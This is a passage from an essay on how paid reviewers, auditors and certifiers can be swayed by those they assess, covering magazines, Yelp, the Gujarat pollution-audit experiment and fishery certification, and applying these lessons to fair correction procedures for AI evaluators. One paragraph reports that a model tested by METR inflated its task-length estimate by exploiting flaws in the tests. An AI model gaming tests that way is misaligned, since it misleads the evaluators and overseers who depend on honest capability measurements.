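The magazines apparently rewarded advertisers with extra praise, but advertising had no statistically significant effect on unfavourable mentions. This is evidence of favouritism in choosing what to recommend, but it leaves largely open whether advertisers could get a critical article changed.

Some of the influence may also have come from personal contact. A former reporter at one of the magazines told the researchers that reporters often began with a database search, then chose among the eligible funds partly by whether senior people were available to quote. Large advertisers visiting the office often made a point of meeting reporters. If those meetings helped their funds get mentioned, advertising worked partly by giving reporters access to sources, much as developers give evaluators access to models.

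Readers lost little when advertisers' funds displaced others. The magazines weren't good at picking funds, so the displaced ones would have performed about as well. The displaced funds bore most of the loss, since a favourable mention in these magazines was associated with new investment worth 7–8% of a fund's assets over the following year. Consumer Reports, which refuses advertisements, was evidently no better at picking funds. Its recommended American stock funds trailed comparable funds by 0.13 percentage points a month, although the gap wasn't significant after an adjustment for risk.

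A study of wine reviews comes closer to measuring correction. *Does Advertising Bias Product Reviews?* (Reuter, 2009) examined scores in *Wine Spectator*, which accepts advertising, and adjusted for quality using ratings from its competitor *Wine Advocate*, which doesn't. Advertisers' wines scored just under one point higher in *Wine Spectator* than other wines of similar quality. An earlier version of the study linked about half of the difference to the magazine tasting advertisers' wines a second time, which would have given mainly paying companies a way to get scores corrected. The published version found only weak evidence for this. Advertisers' wines were also no more likely to win the magazine's awards than other wines with the same ratings.

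### Disputing a review on Yelp

Business owners don't have to pay to claim their Yelp page, answer reviews publicly or privately, or report a review to the company's moderators. The moderators can remove a review that breaks the site's rules, for example because a competitor wrote it, but they generally don't decide whose account of a bad meal is true. Yelp charges for advertising and for some extras, such as keeping competitors' advertisements off a business's page. Until 2010, advertisers could also choose a favourite review to appear at the top, where readers would see it first, though this didn't change the reviews themselves.

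Yelp also uses software to filter out reviews it considers unreliable. Many owners suspected that the software hid good reviews of businesses that declined to advertise. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) found that Yelp had filtered about 16% of restaurant reviews and that these tended to be more extreme than the rest. They also found no significant difference between restaurants that advertised and those that didn't in how often the software filtered their one-star or five-star reviews.

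This is good evidence against the simplest accusation, that buying advertisements makes the filter favour a restaurant. It is weaker evidence about disputes, because moderators handle reported reviews separately from the software. If they accepted more reports from advertisers, a comparison of filtered reviews wouldn't reveal it.

*FTC Takes No Action Against Yelp Following Year-Long Investigation Into Review System* (Weiss, 2015) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received 2,046 complaints about Yelp between 2008 and early March 2014. The FTC spent nearly a year examining Yelp's software, how Yelp described it to businesses, and how the company prevented its employees from manipulating reviews. It took no action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yelp says FTC has ended 2nd inquiry into its practices, software* (2015). The news came from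 Yelp, and the FTC declined to comment, so the reasons are unknown. The FTC may have found nothing wrong, or too little to support a case.

The appeal court in *Levitt v. Yelp! Inc* (2014) didn't decide whether Yelp had manipulated reviews, though people sometimes cite the case as proof that the company was innocent. Four small business owners alleged that Yelp had used reviews to extort advertising payments from them. According to Justia's summary, the court ruled that such manipulation, "assuming it occurred", didn't amount to extortion, and that the owners had given too few facts to support their claim that Yelp wrote negative reviews itself. Mondaq, a legal news site, quotes the court as calling the alleged threat "at most, hard bargaining". The court left open whether the alleged conduct might break some other law.

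### Equal rules on Trustpilot, unequal use

Trustpilot, a Danish review platform, lets any business flag a review and says that paying businesses get no special treatment when they do. Their subscriptions pay for other features, such as automatic invitations to customers and tools for displaying and analysing reviews. Under this policy, a subscription doesn't buy the removal of reviews, but paying businesses could still benefit more from flagging if they do it more often.

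Suppose subscribers flag 10% of their critical reviews and other businesses flag 2%, because subscribers have more staff to watch their pages. If the platform removes half of the flagged reviews in each group, subscribers will lose 5% of their critical reviews and other businesses will lose 1%, even though the platform treated every flag alike. Almost no business will flag an undeserved five-star review of itself, so the removals will raise scores, especially for subscribers.

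Invitations can raise a rating even more, without removing any reviews. If a business with 20 reviews averaging 3 stars invites its regular customers to write reviews and receives 80 more averaging 4.5, its average will rise to 4.2. Those reviews may all be honest, but the business has paid for a better chance of good results, as AI developers do when they buy private tests from leaderboards.

### The Better Business Bureau sold points

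The Better Business Bureau is a network of North American nonprofits that handles complaints about businesses and grades them from A+ to F. Businesses can pay for accreditation, and until late 2010 accreditation earned points towards the grade, so a business that paid got more points than an otherwise identical one that didn't.

That November, ABC News reported that two small businesses in Los Angeles had gone from grades in the C range to A+ soon after paying to join. One also had a complaint removed from its record. Other business owners had registered a fictitious company named after the militant group Hamas, and it received an A−.

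Richard Blumenthal, then attorney general of Connecticut and later the senator who questioned OpenAI's terms for METR, had pressed the Bureau to stop counting accreditation in its grades. The Bureau agreed within days of the broadcast. In 2013, the national organisation expelled its Los Angeles branch for failing to meet its standards. These examples don't establish how often branches changed grades improperly. But the points for accreditation were part of the published formula, so paying gave businesses an advantage even if no employee broke the rules.

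### What the 2024 rule prohibits

In August 2024, the FTC issued a rule on consumer reviews, which took effect that October. It prohibits businesses from buying or selling fake reviews and from using unfounded legal threats, physical threats or intimidation to suppress negative ones. A business that hides reviews because they are negative may not present the rest as all or most of those it received. Businesses also may not present a review website they control as independent.

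The rule allows a website to withhold reviews for reasons such as abusive language or private information, provided it applies the same criteria to favourable and unfavourable reviews. But a business may still flag only unfavourable reviews, and a platform may still sell tools that make them easier to find and answer. The rule does not require platforms to give every business an equal chance to dispute a review, or to give customers the same chance to report an undeserved favourable one.

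### Safeguards behind the null results

The two newspapers in the mutual fund study got less than 4% of their advertising revenue from fund advertising, compared with at least 15% at the magazines, so they had less to lose by offending a fund company. Reuter and Zitzewitz suggest that the newspapers may also have had more reputation at stake and attracted journalists who particularly disliked bias. With only five publications, it is impossible to tell which of these mattered most.

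Yelp's null result concerns a decision made by software, which leaves employees less room to do favours than people have when choosing which fund to praise. Concealing names seems to protect less well than using software. *Wine Spectator* says it tastes wines blind, yet advertisers' wines still scored slightly higher. Part of that difference may reflect the magazine's taste in wine, but blind tasting can't prevent favouritism if someone who knows the names decides which wines get a second tasting.

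An AI evaluator could copy Yelp by deciding in advance which complaints lead to a retest and applying the same rule to every developer. Copying the newspapers would be harder. METR does so on the financial side by relying on other funders, but a red-team firm that earns most of its income from three or four developers would first have to find other customers.

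## Certification bodies: what changes when the inspected company stops paying

A certification body, or certifier, inspects a factory, product or business and decides whether it meets a written standard. Researchers studying certification have been able to change the payments and check the certifiers' reports against new measurements, whereas economists who studied magazines and Yelp had to rely on the payments companies already made.

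### Who can ask a certifier to reconsider

Usually the company that wants the certificate chooses the certifier and pays its fee. An accreditation body supervises the certifier and normally charges it for this. The company has a reason to look for a lenient certifier, and the accreditation body is supposed to ensure that no certifier is lenient.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes the rules many certifiers follow, distinguishes appeals from complaints. An appeal is a request from the assessed company, or the product's supplier, for the certifier to reconsider its decision. Anyone dissatisfied with the certifier's work can file a complaint. A factory can therefore appeal if the certifier wrongly fails it, but the people living next door can only complain if the certifier wrongly passes it. The certifier might still reopen the case after a complaint, but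 an appeal is the stronger remedy, and companies will only use it to get a better result.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. In response, the state's High Court required the more polluting plants to hire private auditors. The auditors were to visit each plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme had safeguards on paper. For example, an audit firm couldn't keep the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report.

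By 2009 nobody trusted the audit reports. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe how they worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

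Each plant in the new system had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised by the researchers for the study. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later, at the same places and with the same methods. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

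Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, whose auditors weren't expecting it. The results were especially bad for dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the repeat readings put 59% over it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

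| | Plants hire their own auditors | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to repeat visits | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

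The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research centre behind the study, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants combined, which can leave the impression that both fell. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the average reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

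The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters. The regulator's records suggest they did so because only they were likely to face severe penalties after an honest report. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. It did so in under 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

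The old system hardly needed a correction channel, because a plant could agree on the result with its auditor in advance. The repeat visits corrected errors that nobody in the system had a reason to report, like those that left developer A's score too high in the earlier example of two AI developers.

### Which part of the package worked

The experiment changed everything at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking payment away from the plants. Suppose a false report earns an auditor *L*, in bribes and future business. If someone catches it, which happens with probability *q*, the auditor loses *P*. A purely selfish auditor will be honest only if

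*q* × *P* > *L*.

In the old system, *q* was close to zero and *L* was well above zero. Random assignment lowered *L*, because a plant couldn't rehire an obliging auditor. Repeat visits raised *q*, and accuracy pay raised *P*. The higher fee covered the cost of taking the measurements and raised *P* by giving auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off. A particular auditor might have become honest after any one of these changes, or only after all of them.

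The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. A central pool would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Without checks, auditors could keep a higher fee without doing better work. If auditors were checked but not randomly assigned, they would still have a reason to be known for leniency.

Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Auditors in the old system also became more accurate after a repeat visit to one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomised, and something else could have changed at the same time. But both suggest that checking auditors' work matters a great deal, whoever pays for the audit.

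This makes Gujarat's next step a little worrying. In 2012 the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, a fixed fee and repeat measurements, and in 2015, with the High Court's permission, they introduced part of the plan. Software now assigns auditors at random. The inspected companies are paying again, but the fee is fixed and they can no longer choose their auditor. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funded the study, reports that in 2019 officials were still reading audit reports themselves instead of sending academics to repeat the measurements. The officials gave no reason. 3ie suggests that they may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have resisted.

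Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports how often auditors have filed false reports since 2015. Gujarat may have kept the parts that were easy to automate but left out the part that deterred false reporting.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme but adopted none. India's national government introduced random assignment of auditors in its own audit rules in August 2025, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that random assignment won't make auditors independent without pooled payment, rotation and penalties for false reports.

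### Supply-chain audits

Clothing and toy brands also use auditors to check working conditions in their suppliers' factories, and these audits can fail badly. In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits, weeks after auditors had certified that it met a respected labour standard.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The brand paid for some audits, and the factory or its agent paid for the others. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories can't explain the results.

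| Feature of the audit | Difference in reported violations |
|---|---|
| Factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| An auditor had inspected the factory before | 4% fewer |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained auditor | About 0.14 more |
| More years at the auditing company | More, but by less each year |
| A graduate degree on the team | No clear difference |
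| Men and women on the team, instead of only men | 7% more |

The average audit listed 6.5 violations, so 8% is about half a violation. A team would miss roughly the same number if its best-trained member had taken four fewer courses. The effect of experience seems to peak after about nine years with the company, possibly because veterans feel freer to overlook minor breaches.

The effect of payment looks small next to the 80% drop in Gujarat, but the two figures measure different things, and the settings also differed. In the audits Short and colleagues studied, the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and most factories probably couldn't choose their auditor. The study may therefore have come closer to measuring the effect of the fee alone. If so, whether a company pays its inspector matters much less than whether it can replace that inspector.

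The study wasn't an experiment, and nobody repeated the inspections, so an auditor who listed fewer violations might have been lenient or might have visited in a better year. The auditing company said that brands didn't decide who paid based on a factory's record, but the researchers couldn't verify this. If this is true, favouritism is the likelier explanation.

### A fishery and its critics

The Gujarat and supply-chain studies measure what auditors report but provide little evidence about who can get a report changed. The Marine Stewardship Council, a London-based nonprofit that licenses a label for sustainable seafood, provides more direct evidence. Beyond the usual appeals and complaints, it lets outsiders formally challenge a decision to certify.

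The Council writes the standard, and a separate certifier applies it to each fishery. The fishery chooses the certifier and typically pays it between $15,000 and $120,000. To pass, the fishery must score at least 60 out of 100 on each of 28 indicators and average at least 80 in each of three areas: fish stocks, the ecosystem and management. A fishery that scores between 60 and 80 on an indicator can still pass on condition that it improves within five years.

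HuffPost's *Protecting B.C. Salmon Stocks* defends the scheme by pointing out that the Council takes no money directly from fisheries or certifiers. But the Council charges companies to use its logo, which brought in $10.2 million in 2011, about half its budget. Certifying fewer fisheries would leave those companies with less fish to sell under the logo.

| | Fishery that pays for the assessment | Outside objector |
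|---|---|---|
| Certifier | Chooses it | Has no say |
| Before the final draft | Reviews a draft ahead of the public comment version | Comments on public drafts; the certifier must answer in writing |
| After the final draft | Can object within 15 working days | Can object within 15 working days, normally only after taking part earlier |
| Cost | The assessment fee; an objection costs extra | Up to £15,000 per objection until August 2010, then up to £5,000 |

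Outsiders get far more than the injured company did in METR's investigation of OpenAI. They can see drafts, and the certifier has to reply to them on the record. The main inequality is that it is harder for them to win than for the fishery. During the assessment, the fishery only has to persuade the certifier it pays. An objector who waits for the final draft has faced a much stricter test. Under the rules in force in 2010, a lawyer acting as adjudicator could send a score back only if the certifier had made an important factual mistake, ignored important information, or reached a score that no reasonable certifier could have reached. Serious procedural errors also counted. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010) quotes the Council as saying that the procedure wasn't meant to judge the fishery against the standard again.

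An objection could therefore fail even if the objector was right about the state of the fish stock. In 2009, conservation groups objected to the certification of Pacific hake, whose numbers had fallen sharply since the 1980s. During the assessment, scientists had published a new estimate indicating that the stock was in more danger than previously thought. The adjudicator ruled that the certifier was entitled to disregard the estimate because it came out after the assessment began, and that the fishery could have passed anyway.

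### How often objections succeed

Christian, Ainley and colleagues (2013), in *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications*, found 19 formal objections since the scheme began. Only one, from the government body Marine Scotland, stopped a certificate. Marine Scotland objected after the Faroe Islands had left international talks on mackerel and set their own catch limit. In the other 18 cases the fishery got its certificate, although one of those objections ended in an agreement. One Danish conservation group withdrew its objection because of the cost, and a Danish citizen never paid the fee.

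The 19 objections led to only one refused certificate, and at the later fee of about $8,000 each they would have cost about $152,000. Competitors have also used the procedure. In 2011, groups including an association of tuna-fleet owners objected to the certification of a large Pacific tuna fishery and lost.

Several of the researchers worked for organisations that had filed objections, such as Greenpeace and Oceana, so they weren't neutral. Their count also leaves out objections that changed a fishery's scores or conditions without preventing its certification.

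WholeFoods Magazine reported that the Marine Stewardship Council sent the journal an official response. The Council's general position is that certifying a fishery with conditions is deliberate, because moving from a score of 60 to 80 is an improvement worth encouraging. Its *The MSC objections procedure*, which covers 2001 until at least late 2019, counts objections in 46 completed assessments. Four in five led to a change in the assessment, and two fisheries were not certified.

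Objectors changed roughly 37 assessments and prevented two certificates. In the terms used for AI evaluations, they could often get a finding reworded but hardly ever reversed. Some of the changes were useful. For example, the Council reports that after an objection to a Chilean hake fishery, the parties agreed on better data and on measures such as a device to keep albatrosses away from the cables. But shoppers see only the logo, and for 44 of the 46 fisheries, the objections made no difference to whether the fishery could use it.

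This can also hurt a rival that deserved the certificate. Canada's harpoon boats, which catch only swordfish, got a perfect ecosystem score. The harpooners had hoped certification would set them apart, but the country's longline fleet, which by one estimate also hooks about 100,000 sharks a year, barely passed and won the same label despite an objection.

A low success rate doesn't prove that certifiers favour the fisheries that pay them. Weak fisheries may drop out before the final draft, and some objectors dislike the standard itself more than the way a certifier applied it. There is no figure for how often a fishery gets its scores raised after seeing its private draft. The Council could require certifiers to publish every score before and after that review, and again after the public comments. If scores mostly rose after the fishery's review and seldom fell after the public comments,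 the fisheries that pay would have the better way to get scores corrected.

### The 2025 reforms

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) changed its objections procedure again in February 2025, as a pilot to be reviewed after 12 months. *The MSC objections process* explains that an adjudicator first checks whether the objector is eligible, and then Assurance Services International, which oversees certifiers, examines the objection. It can investigate whether the certifier followed the rules, publish its findings and require corrections. It can also refer the dispute back to the adjudicator. Where it investigates, a small charity no longer has to prove the whole case itself, which should help more than another cut in the fee.

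Objectors still pay a fee, which the Council waives only in exceptional circumstances. They must normally rely on information the certifier already had, so new evidence like the hake estimate might not count unless somebody submitted it in time. Complaints about a certifier's conduct go through a separate process.

### From chimneys to AI models

Repeat measurement is the part of the Gujarat system most worth copying. Anyone can retest a released AI model through its public service, often more cheaply than a college can send staff to a factory. Unreleased models are harder to retest, because the second evaluator also needs the developer's permission and so can't test unannounced. The developer may also have changed the model since the first test, as Anthropic did after Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.

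The finding that the same audit firms behaved differently under different terms probably also applies to AI evaluators, and it suggests that the terms of an evaluator's contract can matter more than its integrity. The supply-chain results support more training and some rotation of staff, but rotation has a drawback when evaluators need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors, who might need assignments of more than a year.

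Paying for accuracy would be much harder to transfer to AI evaluation. The dust limit in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent people measuring the same chimney should roughly agree. But competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and paying them to match each other might only teach them to give the conventional answer. According to Lawfare, the law professor Lesley McAllister has similarly argued that outside inspectors become less reliable and consistent when they have no objective standard to apply. Paying for accuracy would suit mathematics problems or programming tasks better than judgements about risk.

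Random assignment and central payment, which some people have also proposed for AI evaluators, worked in Gujarat with a regulator to enforce the audits. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, yet about 30% of the plants in the study submitted none in a given year. An AI developer that can turn away its assigned evaluator would keep most of its influence, whoever paid the fee. And if no regulator acts on the results, there is less reason to expect more honest reports to make models safer, since the plants that reduced their pollution in Gujarat were the ones most likely to lose their power supply.

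## Rules that would give everyone the same chance to correct a finding

Gujarat's auditors had the backing of a court order and a regulator. Most AI evaluators work under private contracts, so the rules on who may correct a finding come mainly from those contracts, the evaluators' own policies and voluntary standards. The standards published since 2025 cover in detail who pays the evaluator and what it may see, but include much less about what happens when someone thinks it has made a mistake.

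### Editorial control, pay and recusal

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, the first set of standards for evaluators of the most advanced models. Under AEF-1, evaluators should control what they test, how they test it and how they present the results, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the standard for the principle that pay shouldn't depend on the findings. Kalkar and colleagues cite its recusal rule, under which people don't evaluate a company if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in it.

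Banning contingent pay prevents only the crudest pressure, since a developer can still withhold future work or access. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes this point and calls for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. Under Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, announced in September 2026, the developer still pays.

Developers' own documents contain fewer safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry group of leading developers, lists "independence of judgment" among the features of a good assessment but has no rule on who decides the final wording. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes more specific terms. OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, promised that payment would never depend on their results, and reviewed and approved what they published. One contract excerpt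 treats the agreement's terms as confidential, so an assessor might have needed permission even to disclose them. OpenAI has since let METR publish without its approval.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives detailed advice on designing tests but doesn't discuss pay, recusal or editorial control.

| Document | Editorial control | Pay that depends on results | Recusal | Correcting a finding |
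|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as later papers describe it | Evaluator controls scope, methods and presentation | Ruled out | People with direct equity, personally or through immediate family | Not part of those descriptions |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Auditor chooses its methods; company may not unduly influence conclusions | Ruled out, but considered insufficient | Lead auditors with direct equity; others disclose theirs | Company can correct facts, add evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions |
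| *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | "Full editorial control" for the evaluator | Ruled out | Disclosure, rotation and cooling-off periods; no blanket exclusion | Developer has limited time to report factual errors |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Company can't suppress or alter findings | Ruled out, including bonuses for finding more failures | Same equity rule as AEF-1 | Company can dispute final findings before a panel |
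| Frontier Model Forum | Silent | Silent | Silent | "Iterative feedback cycles", with no procedure |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | OpenAI approves publications | Ruled out | Silent | Part of OpenAI's approval, which covers "factual accuracy" |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Advice on finding faulty tests, with no procedure |

Wherever the last column contains a right to correct a finding, it belongs to the company under evaluation.

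### Who receives a draft, and for how long

An evaluator that shows its draft to only one developer gives that company a private chance to argue. It can prevent this by sending the draft on the same day to every company it ranks, including those that pay nothing and those that refused to cooperate. But if twelve companies each request five corrections and each correction takes three hours to check, the evaluator needs 180 hours, more than a month's work for one person. Sending the draft to more companies also makes a leak more likely.

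Evaluators don't need to wait for governments to agree on these rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance for third-party evaluators. China isn't a member, but evaluators can still email drafts to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

Companies should also see their rivals' draft scores and the settings behind them, so that someone has a reason to point out a score that is too high. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising a model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved its performance by up to 59%. A company that learned its rival had received ten times the budget would have good reason to complain. Secret test questions can't go to everyone, so an outside reviewer would have to check them on the companies' behalf.

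Organisations that a report discusses without ranking them, as METR's report did with Hugging Face, should at least receive the passages about them.

Some evaluators may prefer not to send drafts to anyone. That treats all companies equally and leaves no room for lobbying, but it also lets avoidable errors get published. The grading fault that Liu found in the airline customer-service test made one agent look much weaker than it was. The agent's developers might have spotted the fault quickly if someone had shown them the failed attempts before publication, but the wrong ranking was already public when an outsider investigated.

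Such errors also harm some developers more than others. A famous developer can get its rebuttal into the press the same day, while a small one may lose customers before anybody reads its complaint. A short notice period therefore seems better than none.

The deadline for comments should be fixed in advance, so that a company can't keep commenting until its product has launched. *Embedded Assessments* proposes a "time-limited" opportunity and Kalkar and colleagues propose a "defined" one, but both leave the number of days to the contract. Rating agencies allow hours or days, but checking an AI result may require rerunning a long test. Ten working days would usually be enough. Someone will occasionally find a real error after the deadline, and the evaluator will have to correct the published finding.

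### What a company may challenge

The narrowest rule allows only corrections of factual errors that a third party could check, such as the wrong model version, a misquotation, an arithmetic mistake or a test question with no correct answer. This prevents a company from softening a report through many small wording changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* would allow more, including responses to preliminary conclusions. The narrow rule is harder on the company, since an evaluator can get every fact right and still draw an unfair conclusion. Publishing the company's reply beside the report would deal with most such cases without changing the evaluator's text.

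The rule should also cover errors that help a company. OpenAI's May guidance describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI deserves some credit for using one of its own models as the example.

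Facts can be hard to separate from preferences when the dispute is about how to run the test. OpenAI argues that a test is faulty if its set-up keeps a model from doing something it could otherwise do. That's reasonable, but this standard lets a developer present almost any request for a better score as a correction. The company also asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests the open-source version as a possible common set-up for comparing different companies' models. Codex may be a good choice, but OpenAI's rivals should have the same chance to object to it.

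A workable rule is that an evaluator that changes the set-up at a developer's request should make the equivalent change for every model. Suppose two models both score 50 with a small budget and would both score 60 with a larger one. If only one developer asks for the larger budget and the evaluator reruns only that developer's model, it will appear 10 points better than a model that performs equally well. Rerunning every model prevents this, but it could be expensive if there are a dozen of them.

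### Who decides

OpenAI's approval of publications in 2025 covered factual accuracy, so the company that alleged an error could also decide whether there was one. Under *Embedded Assessments*, the evaluator decides. This is quick and protects the report, but the evaluator may be reluctant to admit its mistakes, or too willing to please a developer it depends on.

Kalkar and colleagues propose an outside panel for disputes that retesting doesn't settle. The company would first document its objection or what it had fixed, and the evaluator would retest, checking that the fix hadn't caused new problems. The panel would consist of other qualified evaluators who had no part in the original work. A protected reserve would pay them, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto the review. The weakness is that, as Kalkar and colleagues warn, qualified evaluators are few and often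 share professional and social circles with developers' staff, so panel members may know people on both sides.

Panels also take time. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests arbitration that doesn't significantly delay the audit. The evaluator could publish on schedule, mark the disputed finding, and amend it later if the panel disagreed with it.

Redactions need a separate decision, because a company can have a good reason to remove something true. *Embedded Assessments* describes a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that would let a developer remove commercially sensitive information, among other things, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. But a bad result is often commercially sensitive, so it matters a great deal who interprets the rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* would send disputes over redactions to arbitration too.

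### What the public log contains

A log would show who asked for each change and when, what the evaluator decided and why, and how any score moved. This would make reports harder to reword quietly. Outsiders could also count how many accepted corrections raised scores and how many lowered them.

*Embedded Assessments* suggests publishing disagreements the two sides couldn't resolve. Publishing accepted requests matters at least as much, since they changed the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* would include companies' responses in the final record "where appropriate", along with how the auditors dealt with them. Kalkar and colleagues would keep unresolved issues visible in the assessment record, but the full record would go only to the company, the oversight body and, when necessary, a regulator or court. The public would get a structured statement of the result, its scope and its limitations.

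Published logs of requested changes can reveal secrets, and companies may hesitate to ask for legitimate changes if journalists will read the requests. The evaluator can describe a sensitive request in general terms, such as "removed details of a security weakness; no effect on conclusions".

A log would also complement the four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which describe how much confidence readers can place in an audit. The levels run from AAL-1, which is about the best of current practice and costs an estimated $300,000–600,000 per audit, to AAL-4, at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Readers would benefit from having both the log and the assurance level, because an auditor could have excellent evidence and still have heard objections from only one side.

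### Whether withdrawal is public

*Embedded Assessments* discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings, though the public would still learn the engagement's purpose and dates. This is better than the silent exit METR offered four companies in 2026, because readers would know that a report was missing. But a developer could still withhold the most serious findings, and the paper itself recommends guarantees that developers can't block publication.

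The case for allowing some kind of withdrawal is that voluntary evaluations happen only if developers agree to them. Disclosing every withdrawal will deter some developers. It may also be unfair to a company that withdraws for an innocent reason, such as cancelling the model. It would help if each side published a short explanation, and readers could judge whether to believe them.

### Corrections from users, rivals and critics

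Evaluators can't give everyone advance notice, so users and critics need a way to request corrections after publication. The evaluator could provide a public form, ask for evidence, and answer within the same deadline it sets for companies. This would bring in more reports of scores that are too high, but also many weak complaints, some from competitors. Requiring complainants to identify a specific error and publishing their affiliations would discourage the worst complaints, though the evaluator should be able to withhold the names of employees who could face retaliation.

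Kalkar and colleagues come closest to this. The oversight body they propose would check randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones and those "flagged by credible complaints", so not every check would depend on someone complaining. On a smaller scale, the Frontier Model Forum recommends replicating tests in which a developer's model came out just below a danger threshold, because an error there is likely to have helped the developer.

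### What the law requires

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) cites Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers developers' evaluations of their own models, and Article 92, which covers evaluations by the EU's AI Office and third parties. The paper proposed a taskforce to vet outside evaluators and audit their results. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act is more demanding, though signing it is voluntary. *Embedded Assessments* quotes the Code's requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

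California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. The state enacted two more laws in September. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations, but no developer has to use one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register by 2029.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, concerns developers' own safety protocols and incident reports. Kalkar and colleagues list no New York measure among American laws and bills on independent verification. The table gives the status of the others as of October 2026.

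| Measure | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Sets up a voluntary pilot with up to five verification organisations |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Commissions a study of whether such organisations would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Would create a voluntary licence for them |
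| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Would require licensed evaluators to assess the largest developers every six months |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Would require audits twice a year by licensed evaluators and override some state AI laws |

Illinois requires auditors to be "financially independent" of developers, but it tells each developer to "retain" an auditor, which appears to let the developer choose its own.

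Two other provisions would make a fair correction channel more important. The Great American AI Act would protect evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Developers then couldn't intimidate them with lawsuits, but a company with a wrong score couldn't sue either, so its only remedy might be the evaluator's own procedure. In Connecticut, a verified company can use its verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. If the verification was too generous, it would hurt the case of the person suing the company, who would have had no chance to see the draft.

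### Three remedies

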